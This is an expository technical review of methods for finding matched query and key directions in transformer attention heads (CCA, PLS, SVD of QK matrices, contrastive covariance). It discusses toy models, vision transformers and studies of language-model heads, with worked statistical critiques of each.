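
The method recovered both ranks whenever r₁ + r₂ was no larger than the head's dimension. Above that, the recovered ranks no longer matched the true ones. A low rank means that the head itself gives some dimensions of z₁ little or no room. It isn't really an error in the method, because z₂ cancels out of ΔC, so crowding by z₂ can't distort the estimate directly.

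To find out whether the head uses these subspaces, Lee and colleagues applied the key swap described earlier to the target token and another token chosen at random. If P is the projection onto the recovered subspace, the target's key becomes

k_original + P(k_other − k_original)

and the other key changes in the opposite way. On 51,200 test samples, exchanging the parts in both variables' subspaces moved all the attention from the original token to the other one. Exchanging the parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

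The random comparison is most informative when the subspaces are small. On average, a random 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional head contains half of the squared difference between two keys. As r₁ + r₂ approaches the head's dimension, a random exchange swaps almost the entire key, and the random subspaces did move more attention in those settings.

The swap also tests a whole subspace at once. Rotating the directions within it leaves P unchanged, so the experiment can support a claim such as "these three query directions, as a group, correspond to those three key directions", but not a separate label for each direction.

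### How close this comes to PLS

In this task, PLS on the matched pairs alone would give the same directions. The key's z₂ is independent of the query's, so C⁺ already equals (W_Q B₁)(W_K A₁)', and subtracting C⁻ changes only the constant. The lack of centring makes no difference because the queries have a mean of zero. The successful swaps are therefore almost direct evidence that PLS can recover the right subspaces, provided somebody has already sorted the pairs by the right property.

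Without that sorting, the outcome is less useful. Suppose a researcher who knows nothing about z₁ and z₂ pairs each query with the key it attends to. If the head attends correctly, that key shares both variables with the query, and the cross-covariance is

W_Q(B₁A₁' + B₂A₂')W_K'

PLS would find r₁ + r₂ direction pairs, as long as they fit in the head, but nothing would show which belong to z₁ and which to z₂. Individual pairs would probably mix the two, since both variables are equally useful for the task. CCA would have the same problem, because with little noise its correlations would all be high and close together. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for, and leave a version without human guidance to future work.

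Their design also makes z₁ and z₂ independent, which properties of real words rarely are. Suppose that colour and shape each take two values, coded 1 and −1, and correlate at 0.6 across tokens. We draw queries and keys independently and sort the pairs by whether their colours match. The difference is then

ΔC = 2(b_colour + 0.6 b_shape)(a_colour + 0.6 a_shape)'

where the b's are the directions in which queries carry each property and the a's are the same for keys. The rank is 1, as it should be for a single two-valued property, so the rank gives no warning. But both directions are partly about shape. If queries carry colour and shape equally strongly along perpendicular directions, the recovered direction is 31° away from colour.

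Holding the key's shape fixed, as Lee and colleagues do with z₂, corrects only the key direction. The query direction stays tilted toward shape, because the query's colour still predicts its shape. Whitening corrects both directions. For a single pair, CCA in effect multiplies the query direction by the inverse of the queries' covariance, and projections onto the resulting direction depend only on colour. This is a reason to whiten a contrastive covariance by the ordinary covariances of all queries and keys, even though the contrast has no variances of its own.

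### Feature splitting

Lee and colleagues also looked at how the individual entries of the hidden variables interact. They wrote the score as z_q'Gz_k, where z_q and z_k list all the hidden entries of the query and the key, and G = B'W_Q'W_K A. When the head had enough dimensions, G was strongest along its diagonal, so each entry in the query interacted mainly with the same entry in the key. They call this *feature splitting*, because the experimenter thinks of z₁ as one variable but the head handles its entries separately.

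The number of direction pairs we find therefore depends on the contrast we choose. The result correctly has rank r₁ if the mismatched keys differ in the whole of z₁, and rank 1 if they differ only in its first entry.

A strong diagonal is weaker evidence of splitting than it seems. If all the diagonal entries for z₁ are equal, they are tied like the colour and shape pairs in the earlier example, so we could equally say the head compares r₁ mixtures of the entries.

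### Superposition in queries and keys

*Superposition* means storing more features than dimensions. In a small autoencoder, features can all be perpendicular if the network represents no more of them than it has dimensions, but otherwise some must overlap (*Emergent phases of superposition*, 2026). In the retrieval task, heads with too few dimensions for both variables had large off-diagonal entries in G, so parts of z₁ in the query interacted with parts of z₂ in the key.

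Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this possible, because the correct key only has to score higher than the others. For example, suppose that the hidden variables contain 12 signs in total and the head compares a random 8-dimensional projection of them. The correct key scores 8 on average. Each wrong key scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the best of 15 wrong keys typically scores about 5. The correct key usually scores highest, and larger weights can give it nearly all the attention even when its lead is small. But the head has only eight direction pairs, so they can't match the 12 signs one to one.

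The mismatch can be far greater. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied how many relations between tokens a layer's queries and keys can store. In one construction, each item has its own dimension in the token vectors and a single target to attend to. Each item's key is a random list of +1s and −1s, and its query is a copy of its target's key. With lists of length 64, the correct pair scores 64, while wrong pairs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8. The highest score among 999 wrong keys would usually be around 26.

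A head of length 64 could therefore store 1,000 relations. Each of its 64 direction pairs would put positive weight on about half the items and negative weight on the other half, and none would represent a single relation between two items. CCA and PLS would recover these pairs accurately, and the pairs would be stable with enough data, but no label would describe what any of them represents.

This example is a construction, but Adler also trained heads on such tasks. Performance rose sharply once the total key length, summed over heads, reached a threshold proportional to

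(number of relations) × log(number of items) / (length of token vectors)

When token vectors are long, each key dimension can serve many relations. Splitting the same total length among several heads reduced interference between relations, even when each query had only one target.

Adler's relations are arbitrary, like a list that matches countries with capitals. With a rule such as "pronoun seeks animal", one pair of directions can cover thousands of token pairs. So a head that applies a few general rules is a much better candidate for CCA or PLS than one that has memorized a long list.

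### An autoencoder with an attention head

In the retrieval task, fixed matrices determine how tokens encode their properties. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), training shapes the features as well. The model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input is a list of feature strengths, each either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The model gives each feature a direction, forms a token by adding the directions in proportion to their strengths, and then estimates the strengths from the token.

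They added a head with a QK matrix Ω that compares such tokens. The target score for a query and a key is

Σ T_ij f_i g_j

where f_i is the strength of feature i in the query, g_j is the strength of feature j in the key, and T_ij says how much the head should care about that combination. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for attention that differs from the target.

Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then trained a head to attend when one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. Ω developed one large singular value, whose two singular vectors lined up with the two features. Those features also became perpendicular to all the others, which left 18 features to share eight dimensions.

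The result also held for 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 20 feature pairs whose targets declined from 26 to 7. All 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the targets. In smaller models, alignment also held for 10 to 30 features in 10 dimensions, for head sizes from 4 to 10, for several context lengths and for five random seeds. Alignment failed when features appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the relevant combinations then occurred too rarely in the model's input.

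The singular vectors aligned with the features in order of importance. In a run with four feature pairs, the first left singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500, while the feature it matched hardly moved. The second singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then its feature also moved abruptly, becoming closer to perpendicular to the first. The remaining pairs followed the same pattern. Franco and colleagues infer that singular vectors turn towards features because this reduces the attention error, while features turn away from each other because this reduces the reconstruction error.

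The declining targets matter for this result, because 20 equal targets would have produced tied singular values.

### What the theorems prove

Franco and colleagues' first theorem concerns a head that should respond to a single feature pair, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the query-side features, and Y the same for the key side. The theorem assumes that each feature is present or absent independently with the same probability, that the features span the whole space, and that training reaches the optimum on unlimited data. The optimal Ω then has rank 1, with singular vectors proportional to

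(XX')⁻¹x₁ and (YY')⁻¹y₁

These vectors are *detectors*. A detector for x₁ is a direction that responds to x₁ and as little as possible to the other features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XX' is a multiple of the identity and the detector for x₁ points along x₁ itself.

When there are more features than dimensions, a bilinear score generally can't respond to one feature pair and completely ignore all others. Franco and colleagues therefore define the target attention by a "teacher" head that already has these detectors as its singular vectors. The theorem shows that training recovers the teacher exactly, because only the teacher's Ω produces the same attention on all inputs. The detectors are a sensible target because they give the best least-squares approximation to the ideal response, but the theorem assumes them rather than deriving them from training.

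The difference between features and detectors bears directly on the choice between CCA and PLS. In the Gaussian model from earlier, the cross-covariance between queries and the keys they select is proportional to SxΩSy. If tokens are sums of many independent features with equal variance, Sx is proportional to XX' and Sy to YY'. Substituting the theorem's Ω cancels both inverses and leaves a multiple of

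x₁y₁'

PLS on token vectors would therefore return the features themselves, while CCA and an SVD of the weights would both return the detectors. For example, suppose the query side has only two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The detector for x₁ is proportional to (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to x₂ and 37° away from x₁. PLS is the better choice for comparing a direction with known features, and CCA or the SVD is better for predicting when the head will attend.

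A second theorem allows the features to be spread slightly unevenly. Let e be the largest relative deviation from an even spread, so that e = 0.1 means that some direction has 10% more or less than its even share of the features' total squared length. If both sides deviate equally, the theorem constrains the angle only when e is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated values of 10 to 55 for the layers of the language model GPT-2, so the theorem doesn't constrain the angle there.

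They therefore tested that range in the toy model by stretching a fixed set of features along one random direction. The average cosine between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which they describe as good alignment. This is only moderately better than chance, because the largest cosine between a random direction in 10 dimensions and ten perpendicular axes averages about 0.61. Multiplying the singular vectors by XX', which turns detectors back into features, improved the alignment considerably.

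### Why perpendicular directions cannot match overlapping features

Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so two of them can't both match features that overlap. Suppose that a head has two feature pairs with strengths 3 and 2. The query-side features are perpendicular, but the key-side features are 53° apart. PLS would then decompose

3x₁y₁' + 2x₂y₂'

The first key direction is 13° from y₁, and the second is 50° from y₂. Both query directions are also off by 28°, even though the query-side features don't overlap. The directions would stay the same with any amount of new data, but they would be hard to name, especially the second pair.

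The autoencoder avoids this problem because its features can move. A third theorem shows why they become perpendicular in the case where each side has two features, Ω is fixed, and the first pair has already aligned. The loss includes a penalty on the overlap between y₁ and y₂. If some perpendicular arrangement produces the right attention as well as any other arrangement does, every solution with the lowest loss has y₂ perpendicular to y₁.

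In a language model, factors outside a given head may keep features overlapping. For example, the features for "dog" and "wolf" may overlap because both predict similar words. Many heads and later layers also read these features, so training can't rearrange them to suit a single head. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability reports, lists superposition across the heads of a layer as an open question. Neither toy model can address it because each has only one head.

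Franco and colleagues also gave heads more feature pairs than they had dimensions. In a head of size 5 with up to ten pairs, the most important pairs kept their own singular vectors, and all the least important ones shared the last. The features mixed less than in the retrieval task, probably because the declining targets determine which features are sacrificed. This suggests that a head's strongest direction pairs may each represent a single feature pair even when its weakest combines several, but only if some features are much more important to the head's task than others.

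### Competition between keys and position

Both experiments include a softmax, but the competition between keys is easier than in text. Each query attends over 16 keys in the retrieval task and usually four in the autoencoder, and the features occur independently in every key. In text, the candidate keys often share the matched property, as "dog" and "bone" did in the earlier example. The autoencoder is also trained on a target for each attention weight, whereas a language model is trained only on its errors in predicting words, which doesn't constrain scores that don't affect the output.

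To account for competition between keys, Franco and colleagues analyse *relative attention*, a key's score minus the average score of the other keys. They split it into contributions from each singular vector pair. By the end of training, one singular vector pair supplied almost all the relative attention when a token pair contained one relevant feature pair. When no relevant features were present, the contributions stayed spread out. They call the concentrated pattern *sparse attention decomposition*, and researchers can look for it without knowing the features.

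The retrieval task leaves out position, but Franco and colleagues tested rotary position embeddings in an extension of the autoencoder. Three feature pairs had targets that didn't depend on position, and a fourth had a target that rose and fell with the distance between the tokens. All four aligned with the singular vectors of Ω at distance zero. The head placed the first three in slowly rotating planes, where distance has little effect, and the fourth in a faster plane. However, the fourth target was a cosine with exactly that plane's frequency. A preference for the previous token has no single frequency, so a head would have to spread it over several planes, and one direction pair might no longer describe it.

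## Direction pairs read from the weights of trained models

Researchers can compare each direction in a toy model with the features they put in, but they can't do this for a trained model. The trained weights contain no measurement error, however, and an SVD of a head's QK matrix, Ω, needs no sample of text, so anyone who repeats it gets the same direction pairs. It is unclear whether a pair describes anything the head does with real inputs.

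An early proposal, from 2022, was to take the SVD of a language model's weight matrices and compare each singular vector with the vectors the model uses to predict words. If the closest words shared a theme, such as fire, that theme became the vector's label. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, note that this work covered the feed-forward weights and the weights that determine what a head copies, but not the QK matrix. A shared theme is weak evidence of a mechanism, because latent semantic analysis, a much older method, produces themed word lists without any neural network, by taking the SVD of a table of word counts per document.

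The SVD of Ω also depends on how a researcher treats the learned gains. Before a token vector reaches a head, most models normalize it and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. A researcher can count the gains as part of the token vector or as part of Ω. This choice doesn't affect the attention scores, but it can change the singular vectors. Suppose Ω is diagonal with entries 4 and 3, and the gains are 1 and 2. Moving the gains into Ω doubles the second entry twice, once for the query and once for the key. The entries become 4 and 12, which reverses the order of the two direction pairs.

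### Matched directions in vision transformers

Pan and colleagues applied the SVD to Ω in 16 vision transformers from six families. They call each matched pair of singular vectors a *mode*. To find out what a mode represents, they searched the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set for the eight in which the mode produced the largest attention scores. They coloured each image red where patches projected strongly onto the query direction and cyan where they projected strongly onto the key direction. In one mode, red covered an animal's face and cyan covered its eyes, nose and mouth. In others, the lower part of a car attended to its upper part and wheels, a fish attended to the person holding it, and the background attended to food.

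These are vivid examples of "query wants, key offers" pairs, but it is hard to tell how typical they are. Pan and colleagues describe many modes as interpretable but don't report what fraction are, and they hand-picked the modes in some of their displays. Labels based on eight images out of 50,000 carry the same risk as labels based on a few top tokens. A stricter test would also show judges the same kind of display for random direction pairs, without telling them which pairs are random.

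Pan and colleagues measured similarity more than meaning. If the two directions in a mode point the same way, tokens attend to tokens like themselves. The average cosine between the two directions, weighted by singular value, was high in early layers and generally fell with depth, although in several models it rose again near the output. Token vectors in these models tend to resemble each other whatever the image shows, so the researchers also subtracted the average cosine between patches from unrelated images. The downward trend remained, but the preference for similar tokens was weaker.

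They checked the trend against actual attention, using 2,001 photographs that each contain one odd object among several similar ones. In most models, patches in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and patches in later layers gave more attention to the background and to different objects. This agrees with the trend in the weights, but the comparison averages over whole layers, so it doesn't test any single direction pair.

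### Separating position from content

A mode may respond to where a patch is rather than to what it shows. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by writing each token vector as a sum of three parts:

- the average over all images and positions,
- the extra average at that token's position,
- the remainder, which the paper calls content.

The paper applies this method to 5,000 ImageNet images in two models, a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images and a DINOv2 trained without labels. Each model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 direction pairs per head, for a total of 9,216 pairs. For each pair, the method projects the parts of the query and key tokens onto the two directions, multiplies the projections by the singular value, and squares the result. Unlike the singular value alone, this "energy" reflects how strongly real images project onto the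 directions.

Interactions between content in the query and content in the key had the most energy in both models, followed by interactions between content and position. The content-position interactions had more energy in DINOv2 than in the supervised model. Most pairs specialized in one kind of interaction, even when other pairs in the same head specialized in another.

The paper tested the split by training linear classifiers to predict a patch's position. They were almost perfect on full token vectors from early layers, but no better than chance on the content part. The second result follows almost automatically from subtracting the average at each position, because this gives every position the same mean, and a linear classifier of this kind can't beat chance when all the classes have the same mean. The content part could still carry information about position in other ways, for example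 if patches at the edge of an image vary less than those in the centre.

The energy figures also include any component that all the keys in an image share, even though the softmax cancels its effect. For example, the patches in a dark photograph may all share a "dark" component, which counts as content because it differs between images. This component can add content-content energy without changing where any patch attends. Content probably drives much of the attention in these models, but the energy shares may overstate how much. Subtracting each image's average key before measuring the energy would remove this problem.

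### What a large singular value does and doesn't show

The first direction pair in an SVD is not necessarily the main thing a head searches for. An SVD orders pairs by singular value, which does not account for how much real tokens vary along each direction, as the comparison with CCA and PLS showed. If the projections are independent with mean zero, a pair with a singular value of 20 and standard deviations of 0.05 on each side adds a term to the score with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A pair with a singular value of 2 and standard deviations of 1 adds a term with a standard deviation of 2, 40 times as large.

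Two features can also score highly together without ever occurring together. Suppose a head has learned to match pronouns with animals, so that the query for a pronoun points towards the key for an animal in the head's 64-dimensional space. The model's other features also have keys in that space. If there were 10,000 of them, all of equal length and in random directions, the closest to the animal key would have a cosine of about 0.45 with it. A pronoun would therefore score that feature almost half as highly as an animal, even if the feature were a programming symbol that never appears in the same text as a pronoun. Training wouldn't correct the match, because it causes no errors if the two never occur together. Someone who read only the weights could mistake it for a match the head had learned to make.

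Evidence from trained models confirms that the largest singular values can be a poor guide. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found that pairs with small singular values increasingly carried content in the deeper layers of DINOv2, whereas a few pairs with large singular values held most of the energy in the supervised model. Ranking by singular value is therefore more informative in some models than in others, and identifying those models requires examining their activations.

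### Sparse attention decomposition in language models

Franco and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models, using the sparse attention decomposition they had observed in their autoencoder. Their task was *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the bag to" with the correct name, here "Anna". Earlier studies had identified which heads small models use for this task and which token pairs those heads attend to.

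In Pythia-160M, a small model with public copies of its weights from throughout training, they split the relative attention of these heads into contributions from the 64 singular vector pairs. They measured how concentrated the contributions were with

S = (average size of a contribution)² / (average squared contribution)

which is 1 if all the contributions have equal size and 1/64 if only one differs from zero. S fell as training progressed. When they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, the fall disappeared. The concentration therefore comes from the particular directions of the singular vectors, not from a few large singular values. In fact, the largest contributions often came from pairs whose singular values were among the smallest.

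Franco and colleagues also counted how many pairs were needed to match or exceed a head's total relative attention. In trained Pythia, one to four were typically enough, and most of the counts in GPT-2 were small too. These counts are weaker evidence than the rotation test, because positive and negative contributions cancel in the total. For example, if the contributions are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2, and the first contribution alone exceeds it even though the other three are also large. Even if the 64 contributions were random numbers centred on zero and their total happened to be positive, the three largest would typically add up to more than that total.

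The rotation test supports the claim that singular vectors are special directions for these heads, but it doesn't show that each vector corresponds to a single feature. Franco and colleagues point out that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that many features share. Concentration also varied across the heads, which they suggest may be because some heads use more features at once.

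### Several functions in one head

If a head uses only a few of its directions for a task, the model should be able to do that task without the rest. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested this in GPT-2 Small in *Beyond Components*. They took the SVD of every head's QK matrix, of the weights that determine what it copies, and of the feed-forward layers. They gave each singular direction a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trained the multipliers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many multipliers as possible towards zero.

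The results varied by task:

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gendered pronoun | 97% | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Greater number | 95% | not applicable | 0.33 |

Ahmad and colleagues say that removing over 95% of the directions has a minimal effect on performance. That is fair for pronouns, but hard to reconcile with an exact-match score of 0.33. The percentages also cover all the components together, so they don't show how many QK directions the model needs.

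The selected directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than directions with the largest singular values or directions picked at random. This test intervened on the whole model, so it adds to the evidence from relative attention that the most important directions don't always have the largest singular values. However, the multipliers can only strengthen or weaken fixed singular vectors, so if the model uses a direction halfway between two of them, the method has to keep both.

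Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, which matters for the indirect object task. Its seventh direction separated names (average projection +3.5) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.4). Its 28th direction responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention than at later ones. Its first direction responded overwhelmingly to the first token in the text, whatever that token was.

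The first direction has the largest singular value but resembles the attention sinks described earlier, so reporting only the top pair would miss the directions that deal with names. The other examples aren't yet direction pairs either, because they cover only which tokens project onto one direction and not what a token that projects onto its partner would attend to. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established the causal role of each direction.

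### Labelling the directions behind a single attention choice

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, ACC++, which identifies the directions that produced a single attention choice. ACC++ projects the output of each earlier component onto each singular vector of Ω and treats every combination of component and direction as a candidate *signal*. It estimates how much each signal affects the attention weight, then removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the explanation.

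ACC++ measures the attention weight after the softmax, so it accounts for competition between keys. An earlier version by Franco and Crovella (2025) used a linear approximation and chose components and directions separately. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, ACC++ reduced the average explanation from 639 connections to 154. Most of the signals used a single singular direction.

ACC++ also provides the best available estimate of how often these directions are interpretable. Franco, Rohr and colleagues collected signals from 100 indirect object prompts and searched a large collection of text for the token pairs that most activated each signal. One language model wrote a short description of each signal from these examples, and another judged whether the description fitted each example in a mix of top and random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted top examples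 significantly more often than random ones, after a correction for the number of tests.

By this standard, 63% of 13,406 signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% of 15,316 in Pythia-160M, and 31% of 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. These percentages count every description that beat chance, including imprecise ones. In GPT-2 Small, the judge typically accepted 85% of the top examples, but only 68% of the examples it accepted were top ones. Some descriptions are correspondingly vague, such as "predictable continuations". The share is lowest in Gemma, the largest model, but with only three models, all from different families, size may not be the reason.

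Some signals are specific enough to explain a difference in behaviour. When the recipient's name came second in the opening phrase, head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small received a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, it didn't fit that description, and the head received more general signals about sentence structure instead. A single label for the head, such as "finds the recipient", would not show this difference.

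ACC++ keeps removing signals until attention falls, so the selected signals are causal by construction, and the removal step doesn't test whether their descriptions are correct. In a separate test, removing subsets of the signals often changed task performance while leaving the token vectors almost the same, with a cosine similarity near 0.99. The change in performance therefore doesn't come from damaging the token vectors as a whole.

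The studies so far differ in how they use data and in what they compare with chance.

| Study | How data enter | Comparison with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Images that activate a mode most | Similarity of unrelated image patches |
| *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* | Energy over 5,000 images | Guessing position from content |
| Franco and colleagues | Contributions to attention on one task | Randomly rotated singular vectors |
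| Ahmad and colleagues | Effect on predictions in three tasks | Random singular directions |
| Franco, Rohr and colleagues | Effect on individual attention weights | Random text examples |

Only the random text examples test a label. The rotated singular vectors test whether the directions themselves are special. A convincing direction pair should pass both tests, but no study in the table reports both for the same pairs.

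### An exact chance level for connections between heads

A head can search for a property only if something earlier in the model has written it into the token vectors. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that particular heads in distant layers communicate through a few directions in this way. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the search for such connections to every component in seven language models. For an earlier component with write matrix W and a later one with read matrix R, the strength of the connection is

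C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is large if the directions that one component writes most strongly are the ones that the other reads most strongly.

If the orientation of either component is random, the expected value of C² is exactly 1/d regardless of the singular values, where d is the length of the token vectors. For GPT-2 Small, d = 768, so the expected value is about 0.0013. Wang also gives an exact formula for the variance, so a standardized score can be computed for each connection without simulation.

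The same formula works for a single query direction u from an SVD of Ω. The share of a component's squared write weight that lies along u is also expected to be 1/d by chance. A researcher could check whether any earlier component's share is much higher than that. If none is, the property the head appears to search for may rarely be present in its input, even if the singular value is large.

Across the seven models, however, 70–89% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above or below this chance level. A score far below it means that the later head reads directions the earlier one avoids. In randomly initialized models, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from chance. Training thus changes the orientation of most heads, so a significant score does little to show which connections matter. Wang therefore selects connections by comparing each one with others of the same type that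 span the same number of layers. In GPT-2 Small, this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads.

Wang tested the resulting map on copying, the ability to repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. One group of 30 closely connected heads in GPT-2 Small included all five heads that behavioural tests had linked to copying. Replacing the whole group's outputs with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's copying ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size in the same layers. The five known heads alone accounted for 60.8%. This shows that weights can be used to find heads that work together, but it doesn't test any particular direction.

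Researchers disagree about whether singular values should count in such comparisons. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that C can be high because a few strong directions line up, even if two heads have little else in common. Their measure leaves out strength and compares only the subspaces that the heads read and write. In GPT-2 Small, its rank correlation with C was 0.84 to 0.89 over all head pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. It also recovered the known heads for the indirect object task more clearly than C did. Wang keeps the singular values because they show how strongly a component transmits along each direction.

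Neither measure shows how often the model uses a connection. Wang checked this for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, by running the model on ordinary text. When the write and read directions of two neurons had an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, the neurons' activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The equivalent check for a direction pair in a head is whether tokens that project far along the query direction appear in the same texts as tokens that project far along the key direction, and whether the head then attends from the first to the second.

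## Direction pairs estimated from the activations of trained models

Direction pairs can be estimated from the queries and keys a model computes when it runs on text. Unlike the weights alone, these activations can show which properties occur together in text. No published study appears to apply CCA or PLS, under those names, to the queries and keys of a single head.

Two papers from October 2026 come close. *Looking Inside LLMs* uses CCA, but to compare the queries of two heads. It computes the canonical correlations between them over a sample of questions, applies the Fisher z-transform to each one, and sums the results to measure how closely the heads are connected. The transform stretches high correlations, turning 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.99 into 2.65, so a few near-perfect correlations can dominate the sum. If the sample has few questions relative to the dimension of the query vectors, chance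 alone will produce such correlations. Two heads with similar queries may also still search for different things, because their keys can differ.

The other paper, *AttSVD* (2026), compresses the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. Before taking the SVD of the keys, it weights them by Q'Q, where the rows of Q are the queries. If this means multiplying the keys by the square root of Q'Q, the singular values are those of the table of attention scores, so they don't depend on the head's basis. That is an advantage over PLS on queries and keys. But the method doesn't centre the queries, so the first direction may reflect a preference that all queries share. *AttSVD* warns that its directions are not named concepts, that they mix position with content, and that they describe one prompt and one head at a time.

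### Heads that look for a category

Lee and colleagues come closer to identifying what a head searches for by applying contrastive covariance, the method from their toy experiment, to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models act as filters. For example, given a list of items and a question about fruit, they attend to the fruits.

Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts to find such heads. Each prompt listed items, with at least five from every category, and then named a category to look for. They kept the three heads that gave the requested items the most attention relative to the others. For each category, they then paired the query at the prompt's last token with the keys of items in that category, and subtracted the average product for the remaining items.

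With five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), every contrast had rank one, so each category gave one query direction and one key direction. Queries and keys formed clusters by category in the space spanned by these directions, and the query clusters had the same arrangement as the key clusters. With 13 categories, the keys of related categories, such as countries, states and cities, lay close together.

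They tested the directions on 1,000 new prompts by swapping the parts of two items' keys that lay in the five-dimensional category subspace. This moved attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal, much more effectively than a swap in a random five-dimensional subspace. It didn't move all the attention, which suggests that the heads also use features that the method missed. The random subspace is an easy comparison to beat, because Llama's heads have 128 dimensions and five random ones contain on average only 4% of the squared difference between two keys. A fairer control would change as much variance as the category swap does.

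### Why the category contrasts had rank one

A rank of one seems to say that a head needs only a single dimension to look for fruit. However, the design of the contrast would give this result almost regardless of what the head does. Every query in the fruit contrast asks for fruit. Let q̄ be the average of these queries, k̄₊ the average key of the fruits, and k̄₋ the average key of the other items. If the queries and keys are otherwise independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the contrast is

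ΔC = q̄k̄₊' − q̄k̄₋' = q̄(k̄₊ − k̄₋)'

This is one column times one row, so its rank is one. Even if fruits differed from other items along ten dimensions of key space, each useful to the head, the contrast would return only the direction from one average to the other.

The independence assumption is nearly right. The list comes before the question, and these models attend only to earlier tokens, so an item's key can't depend on the category named later in the prompt. The query can depend on the list, so some covariance may remain, but the 99% rule for counting dimensions would usually exclude it. For example, if q̄ has length 10 and the two average keys are 2 apart, the rank-one term has a strength of 20. A second relation with a covariance of 1 would account for 1/401 of the total squared strength, or 0.25%.

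Another problem is that the query direction is the whole average query, so it includes anything all the prompts share, such as the format of the question. This may be why the first principal component in the plot by Lee and colleagues separates queries from keys, while the categories differ along the second and third components.

Pooling the categories into one contrast would solve both problems. Suppose there are m equally common categories. Let q̄_c be the average query that asks for category c, k̄_c the average key of its items, and q̄ and k̄ the averages over all categories. The pooled contrast is

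ΔC = Σ (q̄_c − q̄)(k̄_c − k̄)' / (m − 1)

Any component shared by all the queries now cancels. With m categories, the pooled contrast can have rank up to m − 1, or four for five categories, so a lower rank would be informative about the head. The pooled contrast is also an ordinary cross-covariance between average queries and average keys, with one observation per category, so its SVD is PLS.

The 2,000 prompts may be enough for these contrasts, because a contrast only has to estimate averages, which is much easier than estimating a full covariance matrix. They would be few for CCA. A query and a key of 128 numbers each make 256 variables, so there are about 8 samples per variable, far below the 50 that brain researchers recommend for CCA at a correlation of 0.3. If each of the five categories used a fifth of the prompts, it would have 400 prompts, or 1.6 samples per variable. But if each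 number in a query has a standard deviation of 1 around its average, the average of 400 independent queries has an error of length √(128/400), or about 0.57. For an average query of length 10, this tilts the direction by only about 3°.

The variety of items matters more than the number of prompts. If the same thirty fruits appear in all the prompts, adding prompts improves the estimate of the average key for those thirty fruits, but not necessarily for fruits in general.

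### Heads that remember which object is in which box

The second experiment by Lee and colleagues gives better evidence about rank. Each prompt places nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then asks which box holds one of them, such as the jam. Earlier research had found that models can answer in more than one way. With the *order* mechanism, the model tracks that the jam was in the second pair mentioned and retrieves the second box. With the *lexical* mechanism, it retrieves the box associated with the word "jam".

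Lee and colleagues used 3,000 such prompts and kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. For the order mechanism, they contrasted the box whose place in the list matched that of the requested object with boxes in other places. For the lexical mechanism, they made a copy of each prompt that replaced the jam with another object, such as a pen. This changed the object but not its place in the list, so the contrast isolated the object's identity. The order contrast usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical contrast rank 9 or 10.

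Unlike the category queries, the order queries vary within the contrast, because the requested object appears in different places in different prompts. Differences among the nine places alone could have produced a rank as high as eight, so a rank of 2 or 3 reflects the heads rather than a limit set by the number of places. It suggests that the nine places lie along a curve or surface, without a separate direction for each.

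One of these dimensions may come from the object's identity, however. Lee and colleagues asked about the same object in every prompt they used to build the order contrast. If that object was the jam, the matched box was always the jam's box, and the mismatched boxes never were. If a box's key also carries the identity of its object, as the lexical results suggest, the contrast gains an extra term

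q̄(k̄_jam − k̄_other)'

which has rank one, like the category contrasts. Using a single object at least limits this leak to one dimension, since varying the object would have let in the whole lexical relation. A researcher could remove the leak by taking the mismatched key from another prompt in which the jam is in a different place. The subspace does contain information about order, because the swap experiment used new objects and still shifted attention. But if all the sentences in the list have similar lengths, an object's place in the list also predicts its token position, and the head may be using either.

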